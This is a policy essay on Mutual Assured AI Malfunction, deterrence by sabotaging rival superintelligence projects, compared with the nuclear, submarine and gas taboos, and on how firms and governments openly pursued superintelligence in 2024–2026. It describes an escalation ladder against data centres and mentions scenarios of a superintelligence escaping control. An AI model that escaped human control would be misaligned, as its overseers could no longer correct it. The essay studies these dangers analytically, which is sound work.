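Some strategists want data centres to stay vulnerable, so that governments can stop a rival from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data. Within months Wang moved to Meta to lead its Superintelligence Labs.

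### What MAIM claims and what it recommends

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of how the leading AI powers already stand towards each other. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could design weapons that nobody could match, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would be able to because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground. A government that understood this would not try to gain sole control.

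Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this forecast from the accompanying advice. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing on ways to inspect them. They also want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for superintelligence.

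If a rival ignored the warnings, a state would escalate in steps. The table lists each step and its main difficulty. David Abecassis identifies most of these difficulties in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he tests the plan against the usual conditions for deterrence.

| Step | What the state does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on laboratories to learn how far they have got | The same spying can steal the technology |
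| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil a training run | Developers watch a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier copy |
| Open cyberattack | Destroys chips or cuts off their power | Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have |
| Physical strike | Bombs data centres or power stations | The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons |
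| Wider hostilities | Attacks targets unrelated to AI | The aim is now to punish the rival as well as to stop the project, which makes war more likely |

To use the ladder, a state must be able to notice a dangerous project in time and tell it from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

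### The critics and the replies

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. Abecassis doubts that a recursion would be as easy to recognise. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and its share of the work can grow a little with each model, so there may be no single step that seems to justify an attack.

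*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the fullest reply to the critics, argues that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable defence of the threat, but it does not help a norm, because outsiders can condemn a breach only if they can recognise one. Here, the government making the threat would decide what counted as a breach.

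Governments may also misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials ordering sabotage because China is stockpiling advanced chips, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Governments could also miss a real advance. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had relied more on better algorithms than on bigger data centres, which are easier to watch.

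Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that visibility would be poor without MAIM, but a government that has prepared its attacks can act on a mistake faster. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections, which they expect rivals to accept under threat of sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

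Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the most damaging objection, which is that a country loses its project whether it abandons the project or has it sabotaged. If that is the whole penalty, a determined government may as well try, since the sabotage might fail. Abecassis adds that sabotage might only delay the work. In war games he knows of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

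Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government that cannot be deterred. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing all talks and inspections. They doubt that any state would go ahead if it expected the full ladder of responses. This doubt depends on the top steps of the ladder, where the penalty is far greater than the loss of a project and the risk of war is highest.

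Nobody knows whether governments would act this way. Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads, and estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose almost all its power. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is roughly 25%. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how MAIM can be plausible at each step and still unlikely overall.

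Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the proposal to threaten sabotage as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that it was hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". But they thought either might take the risk if a recursion were plainly under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

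### How the threat conflicts with a norm against strikes

A threat deters only if the other side thinks it may be carried out. Under a norm against striking AI facilities, a government that struck one would damage its reputation or alliances, or face sanctions. The more severe these consequences, the less reason a rival has to believe the threat, so a successful norm weakens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

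Threatening to strike superintelligence projects also weakens norms against such strikes. A government that wants its threat believed has to say that the strikes can be justified, prepare for them, and refuse any agreement that would rule them out. Other governments can then cite its arguments to defend strikes of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and want norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" a superintelligence project.

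The conflict is a matter of degree, because a threat can be frightening without being certain. The conflict is also weaker when the sabotage is secret, since nobody can shame an unknown culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage damages a project just as badly if its owners never learn who did it.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norms to change once officials understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Nuclear history only partly supports this expectation, since Eisenhower's campaign to make small nuclear weapons seem ordinary failed.

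### How deterrence has coexisted with the nuclear taboo

Nuclear deterrence and the taboo are compatible because they mostly concern different acts. A president who promises to retaliate threatens second use, which the taboo does not forbid.

Specialists still disagree about how compatible the nuclear taboo is with deterrence. *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use* (Hahn, Scouras and colleagues, 2020) summarises their debate at a workshop in April 2019. Tannenwald said that the taboo had strengthened deterrence between nuclear-armed states by reinforcing restraint, but had probably weakened it against states without the bomb. The German political scientist Frank Sauer thought that the taboo hampers deterrence in general. He argued that living under nuclear threats makes people more afraid of nuclear war, and that this fear strengthens the taboo, which makes their leaders less willing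 to threaten.

MAIM lacks the division of labour that sustains the nuclear arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that it relies on preemption, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison. The threatening state would strike first, at a facility that had not yet harmed anyone. The comparison also weakens their hope that threats will lead to inspections, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks of June 2025.

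During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, and the taboo survived. So a norm can coexist with a threat to break it, at least while nobody tests the threat. But to test this one, the Soviet Union would have had to send armies across a border, which everyone already regarded as aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Who is right depends largely on what other governments think of the bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few governments yet see building it as a grave escalation. Until more do, a state that sabotages a project will look like the aggressor.

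A closer analogue of nuclear deterrence would protect data centres from attack. Hatz describes a suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That threat would support a norm against strikes, but it would protect a superintelligence project as much as a hospital's servers.

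### Can a forbidden act punish a forbidden act?

Doyle (2022), in *Preserving the nuclear taboo after a nuclear first-use event*, asks how the world should respond if a country uses a nuclear weapon. Suppose North Korea used one against an American base, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and North Korea never used one again. Its restraint would come from fear of a second reprisal rather than moral inhibition. The reprisal would have restored deterrence but also confirmed that nuclear weapons are a proper tool of national defence, which the taboo denies. As Doyle told the 2019 workshop, "One does not preserve a taboo by engaging in the behavior it prohibits." He recommends diplomatic, economic and conventional military responses instead.

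Sauer reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In his view, a norm erodes only when others accept a breach of it. Chemical attacks in Syria broke the norm against chemical weapons, but most governments condemned them. A North Korean nuclear attack would likewise be an aberration, whereas an American nuclear response would suggest that civilised countries use nuclear weapons too.

Some at the workshop disagreed and thought that the horror of a second nuclear strike might restore the taboo. Hahn and colleagues also complain that participants accepted Doyle's principle too uncritically. They mention the argument that people need an occasional violation to remind them why a taboo exists, though the first attack would already have reminded them.

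For AI, Doyle's principle applies most directly when the punishment repeats the offence. The clearest example is bombing a data centre in retaliation for the bombing of another, as the United States and Israel reportedly did in Tehran in March 2026. Another is responding to a rival's bid for superintelligence with a crash programme of one's own, which would signal to everyone that the pursuit is legitimate for countries with good enough reasons.

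Sabotaging a rival's bid is different, because the saboteur does not build superintelligence. A strike would weaken the norm against strikes, but it could leave the norm against bids intact, or even strengthen it by showing how seriously some governments take it. Sanctions, one of Doyle's preferred alternatives, would spare both norms, as would cutting chip supplies. But Doyle is describing what to do after the forbidden act, when the offender can still be punished. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a lasting advantage, or escaped control, nobody could punish the offence afterwards. MAIM's supporters therefore want to act early, when the evidence of a bid is weakest.

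### Ways out of the conflict

Governments could forbid strikes except to enforce a treaty, much as most societies forbid private violence but allow police to use force. In *Time* in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries agree to halt advanced AI development and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if anyone outside the agreement broke the halt. Scher and colleagues' plan also allows for disrupting projects as a last resort. Strikes would then be a penalty announced in advance, and it could still be disgraceful for a country to bomb a project on its own judgement.

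The threat of force authorised by the United Nations fails if the violator is the United States or China. Either could veto authorisation in the Security Council, and a coalition that acted without it would be attacking a nuclear power. Participants in the 2019 workshop assumed that the United Nations would readily authorise force even against North Korea, and Hahn and colleagues call that presumption unjustified.

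Another possibility is to tolerate covert sabotage but stigmatise bombing. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (Sagan, 2023) proposes a similar limit for nuclear weapons, under which the United States would never plan to use one on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. The AI version would fit existing habits if Delaney is right that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, and that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Iran's attacks on Amazon have since weakened the claim about physical strikes, although Iran was not trying to stop anyone's AI research.

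The limit would hold until a government could keep hackers and saboteurs out of its project. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone and become "dangerously unstable". A rival would have to accept the project or break the norm against bombing. Supporters of MAIM therefore discourage heavy protection, but companies that followed this advice would leave some of the world's most valuable technology open to thieves.

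Governments might instead protect ordinary data centres and leave declared superintelligence projects exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues already draw this distinction, and it would spare the data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. But a company could train a general model in a commercial data centre, describe it as an assistant for programmers, and never mention superintelligence. As Abecassis notes, a model that gets better at programming probably gets better at AI research too, so the site might keep its protection until the dangerous model was finished. The rule would also penalise companies for being honest about their aims, and Meta could escape it by dropping "superintelligence" from its laboratory's name.

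The most attractive solution is to make bids for superintelligence so disgraceful that hardly anyone attempts one and threats of sabotage seldom matter. Hendrycks's organisation pursues this as well as MAIM. In a November 2026 statement, for example, it condemned Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. Most countries never sought them, so governments have had few occasions to bomb reactors.

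A single holdout would defeat a norm against bids for superintelligence. The nonproliferation norm survived North Korea's bomb because a few dozen warheads do not let North Korea rule anyone else. An equally isolated government that came close to superintelligence might be far more dangerous, and other states would go back to planning strikes on its project. The stigma would make those strikes easier to justify. Israel and the United States justified bombing Iran's enrichment plants by citing the danger of an Iranian bomb, and a government that bombed the only remaining superintelligence project could expect more sympathy than they received.

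## Companies and governments that openly pursue superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

How people talk about their own bids for superintelligence gives some idea of whether such bids are stigmatised. People usually deny a stigmatised aim, give it a milder name or make excuses for it. Iran denies that it wants a nuclear weapon, and India called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Since 2024, by contrast, companies have put superintelligence in their names and mission statements, and the US government has named a task force after it.

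These declarations suggest that investors attach little stigma to pursuing superintelligence, since founders seeking money would not announce an aim that investors would be ashamed to fund. They are poor evidence of what anyone can build, because the same founders have every reason to exaggerate.

| Date | Who | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, a new company | A safe superintelligence, with no other product first |
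| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | An American government programme to reach AGI first |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | To go beyond AGI to superintelligence |
| June and July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| July 2025 | President Trump | To win the AI race |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba | Superintelligence as the final goal, with AGI as a step towards it |
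| November 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | "Humanist superintelligence" |
| October 2026 | The US "Super Intelligence Force" | To keep America in the lead |

### What the companies announced

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that superintelligence was within reach and that they would improve their AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Investors put $1 billion into the company within three months. By April 2025 they valued it at about $32 billion, though it had no product for sale.

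OpenAI had long described AGI as its goal. Altman wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June he said OpenAI was, before anything else, a superintelligence research company.

Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs the same month. In a public letter in July he criticised unnamed rivals who wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the proceeds. He disagreed with them about how to use superintelligence but took it for granted that companies would build it. Rendall and colleagues quote an essay of August 2026 in which he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

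Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself until October 2025. Nine days after the two companies announced new terms, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team.

Anthropic mostly avoids the word "superintelligence." In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used "powerful AI" to mean systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He preferred the term to "AGI," which he associated with science fiction and hype. No other leading American company has come as close to giving the aim a milder name, but Amodei still praised the aim openly and at length.

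### Washington's "super intelligence"

The congressional commission on China's first recommendation for 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that equals or surpasses people in every cognitive domain. AI that capable is close to what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for prohibiting.

The closest Trump has come to ordering a superintelligence project is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance". But the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using the government's data and supercomputers. An official who wanted to build superintelligence could use the same computers, although the order does not set that as the goal.

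Trump had told a conference that July that "America is the country that started the AI race", NOTUS reported. He was claiming credit for something that governments in an arms race normally blame on the other side.

In September 2026 he gave the technology a new name. He first asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, as Kovac reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). Then he told the General Assembly that he would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. By Sinha's account, his words were "Whoever wins AI…and now I say, whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

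An executive order soon required federal agencies to use the new name in official correspondence. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon. The force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. On the White House web page *Lead the World in SI*, officials boast of securing supply chains "to outpace global competitors".

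People usually rename a shameful thing with a milder word, but Trump replaced "AI" with a grander one, "superintelligence." This shows that the word carries no shame in Washington. It is weaker evidence that the government is trying to build what the campaigners fear, because Trump uses the word for all AI, including spam filters.

The order's loose use of the term also makes superintelligence harder to stigmatize, because a stigma needs a clearly separate category. If every chatbot is officially "super intelligence," a demand to ban superintelligence sounds like a demand to ban chatbots. Dulles tried to weaken the stigma against nuclear weapons by making the bomb seem ordinary. Trump has blurred the category of superintelligence, probably without meaning to, by applying its name to ordinary AI.

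He has acknowledged some risk, telling the General Assembly that "we have to be careful". In November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Clayton explained the priority to the *Wall Street Journal* by saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

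### Is China racing?

The Chinese government's public goals are different. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, with the use of AI agents and similar tools exceeding 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". American officials can therefore cite the phrase as evidence that China is racing to build AGI, though it may refer only to systems such as chatbots.

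Some Chinese executives are much more explicit about pursuing superintelligence. Wu called it Alibaba's final goal while the company was spending 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud computing.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk as if they were trying to reach it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who thinks that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat to win favourable policies, as arms lobbies did in the past. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently,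 since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

They are probably right about the public record, but Beijing's silence is weak evidence of either its intentions or shame. Governments often hide weapons programmes for military reasons. Roosevelt hid the Manhattan Project even from Truman, his vice president, and nobody involved thought it disgraceful. Outsiders would struggle to tell a well-hidden Chinese programme from no programme, although its data centres would be hard to conceal. The greater danger may be that American officials act on the belief that China is racing. As Rendall and colleagues point out, China could then feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now.

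### "Safe" and "humanist"

Most companies describe the superintelligence they pursue with a reassuring word. Sutskever calls his "safe", Zuckerberg calls his "personal", and Suleyman calls his "humanist". Suleyman says his version would remain limited and controllable, and he rejects the idea of a race to AGI. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

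Officials once did the same for the hydrogen bomb. In 1956, when fallout had made the tests unpopular, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced progress towards bombs that would produce less of it. He said the latest tests had been important from "a humanitarian aspect" as well as a military one. The physicist Ralph Lapp replied that it was part of the madness of the time that grown men could use that word for a hydrogen bomb. The following year Edward Teller and others told Eisenhower that they could make a "clean" bomb if testing continued.

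Strauss was answering a complaint about fallout, not expressing shame about the bomb, and by answering it he conceded that fallout was a real objection. Seven years later governments banned the tests that caused most of the fallout but kept the bombs. Companies that call their superintelligence "safe" or "humanist" are probably making a similar concession. The words are partly advertising, since customers and recruits will prefer a safe superintelligence, but they also imply that an uncontrolled one would be unacceptable. If a norm grows out of that concession, it will forbid uncontrolled superintelligence and leave each company to say that its own is under control.

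### The call for a slowdown

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public a few days earlier. Amodei called for the slowdown, arguing that new models needed more time for evaluation, and published an essay with a plan. Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

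Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the companies could in theory have slowed down alone, but the companies' proposals depended on one another's cooperation and to some extent on government regulation. OpenAI did put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

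These executives wanted to reach superintelligence more slowly, and none of them called it a shameful goal. Their appeals may have been partly public relations, because a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies' position, and asking for a rule that the government is unlikely to grant commits a company to little. But the executives also annoyed a president whose favour they needed.

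Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the AI industry could measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and years without a crash. Such a standard would stigmatize carelessness, as in aviation, but not the pursuit of superintelligence itself.

Two days after the announcements, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, less than an hour after Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing". The next day Altman and Amodei were due to address the Security Council, and Senator Sanders unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence. Clayton told CNBC that he did not think any American should consider a slowdown a good strategy. Late that month Trump received AI executives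 at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect let the industry police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

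The subscribers' one strong argument is that American courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. But executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made an agreement, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed to allege more than parallel behaviour. Competitors may also lawfully ask the government together for regulation. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the question, and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

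The companies' safest legal way to slow down together is therefore to persuade a government that has rejected the idea. They risk a legal penalty for agreeing to slow down but not for racing. Nuclear powers never had this problem, because no court could stop two governments from agreeing to build fewer missiles.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, because its rivals would not stop too. According to *Time*, the company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

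Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown seven months later is consistent with that reasoning, since he wanted everyone to slow down at once. Then, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if AI has sped up the company's research by enough, or if the company expects it to. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

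Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence of a norm. Anthropic's excuse in February was for breaking a promise, so it is evidence of a norm that companies should keep their safety promises. The company offered no excuse for trying to build ever more powerful AI. The November announcement also doesn't look like public relations alone, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing. The company told prospective shareholders, both as a risk and as progress, that AI would soon be speeding up its own development, and they bought the shares nine days later.

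### Agreement on human control

Governments have agreed more on keeping people in control of AI than on which AI systems to prohibit. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 on the narrower point that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

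In September British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has also indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. The compact therefore gives him a reason to delay a law that he could pass at home.

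Burnham's warning shows real concern about control, and he stated it more plainly than either superpower has, but he did not propose prohibiting superintelligence. Suleyman and Altman could endorse the principle without changing their plans, because both already promise to keep what they build under control.

The principle could still be useful after an accident, as the 2015 statement on embryo editing was after He Jiankui's announcement. If a laboratory lost control of a powerful system, the American, Chinese and British governments would find it awkward to argue that nothing wrong had happened.

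Pope Leo XIV, who has little to gain from the race, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October that granting AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He thinks many of the ethical principles are already known but the world lacks institutions to apply them. His remarks concern who is responsible for decisions, and would not by themselves make a laboratory ashamed of pursuing superintelligence.

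The Catholic Church did not condemn the possession of nuclear weapons until 2017, under Francis. John XXIII had called for a ban on them in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), but in 1982 John Paul II still thought that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. Leo's teaching could also become stricter, but the Church's example suggests that this would take decades.

### How governments first spoke of the bomb

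In the late 1940s governments kept their bomb projects secret without being ashamed of them. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build a bomb. They told Parliament in May 1948, when the defence minister said, in reply to an arranged question, that atomic weapons were among the modern weapons under development. After the United States detected the first Soviet test in 1949, the Soviet news agency TASS claimed that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. This exaggerated Soviet progress, as the founder of an AI company might exaggerate progress today.

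Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel with superintelligence, because it was about whether to build a weapon. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Three months later Truman publicly announced that work would continue on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". He cited the need to defend the country against any possible aggressor and did not apologise. Both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices by the end of 1953.

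Leaders were just as open about using nuclear weapons. In its 1957 defence policy paper, two years after Eisenhower's remark about bullets, the British government relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to make up for smaller conventional forces. As Eisenhower found, open talk of nuclear use did not prevent a norm against it. Dulles's speeches may even have helped the protesters by giving them something to oppose.

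In 1950 a government could openly announce work on a superbomb, but over the next 24 years governments began to justify or play down their nuclear programs. In December 1960 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, told parliament that the reactor at Dimona was for peaceful purposes. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it announced the test openly but said American threats had forced it to build the bomb, and promised never to use it first. India called its 1974 nuclear test "peaceful".

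Early openness therefore shows only that no norm constrains the speakers yet, and is a poor predictor of whether one will form. By that measure, no norm against bids for superintelligence constrains those making them in 2026. The evidence for the nuclear taboo includes private minutes that record Eisenhower's and Dulles's resentment of it. Nothing comparable has emerged from the AI companies or the White House, and Clayton could reject a slowdown on television.

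But the five recognised nuclear powers, which were open about their weapons, did escape the stigma on acquiring them. All five had tested and announced their bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and the stigma fell on those who came later. A norm against superintelligence that developed in the same order would probably condemn the next entrants and excuse OpenAI, Meta and the American government, whose bids are the most advanced.

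The nuclear norms also had time to develop after governments had built the weapons, because people could still oppose each use of a bomb and each new nuclear state as a separate decision. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty eighteen years after Truman's announcement. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, less than half as long, and two of those years have passed.

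## Which acts can be stigmatised: poison gas, submarines and constant AI use

A nuclear weapon was last used in war on 9 August 1945, over Nagasaki. AI use has no such date, because more than a billion people use it, many of them every day. Stigma ought to attach more easily to rare, separate acts than to a tool in constant use. The history of other weapons mostly supports this, but it also shows that a clear and visible offence is not enough to create a stigma.

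### Three rules between the world wars

Between the wars, governments tried to restrict poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared how these rules fared in the Second World War. He graded each by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. By those measures, the submarine rule was about as strong as the gas rule, and the restraints on bombing were the weakest.

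The submarine rule failed first. Under a protocol of 1936, submarines could not sink a merchant ship that had stopped when ordered until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, which did not normally include lifeboats on the open sea. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, had accepted this by 1939. On 3 September, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's commander had mistaken the liner for an armed ship and acted against orders, but over the following year the German navy dropped the limits one by one. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 partly because of German submarine attacks on merchant ships, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

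Restraint in bombing lasted longer, although governments had never ratified the draft rules of 1923 and some advocates of air power argued that terrifying civilians would end wars quickly. Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities until May 1940, then dropped that restraint in stages. The rule against gas held on the battlefields of Europe, but Japan used gas in China and Germany murdered millions with it in camps.

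Legro argues that armed forces have settled ideas about how to win, and that these ideas mattered more than the strength of the rule. The German navy regarded the submarine as a weapon against trade. The Royal Air Force had built its doctrine around bombing the enemy's homeland. Most armies saw gas as a nuisance that slowed an advance, and did not prepare seriously to use it. If Legro is right, a rule holds best when the organisation that would have to break it does not much want to. That is discouraging for AI, because the leading laboratories exist to build more capable models.

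Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, agree that armies were unprepared for gas warfare but argue that the bad reputation of gas was a large part of the reason. They point out that the United States did not gas Japanese soldiers dug into caves on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated with gas. The two explanations are compatible, since soldiers may have disliked gas for practical reasons at first and then had fewer and fewer occasions to change their minds.

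The submarine rule was hard to uphold, even though sinking a ship is a distinct and visible act, because it did not single out a separate weapon. The same submarine could lawfully fire the same torpedo at a warship. Merchant ships then began to carry guns, report submarines by radio and sail in convoy with warships, so each looked more like a military target. To obey the rule, a submarine had to surface within range of those guns, and it had no room for prisoners. Britain had proposed abolishing submarines in 1921, which would have been simpler to police, but France and others wanted to keep theirs.

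Limits on bombing eroded in a similar way, because factories and railway yards stand in cities. A British study of 1941 found that only a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Raids on military targets were already killing people who lived nearby when, in February 1942, the British government told its bombers to aim at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers.

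Nobody was punished simply for breaking the submarine rule. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they did not count this towards his sentence because the British and American navies had done much the same.

### How gas became a weapon apart

The taboo on gas began by accident. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed one. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban mattered. Germany avoided the ban in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and argued that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery.

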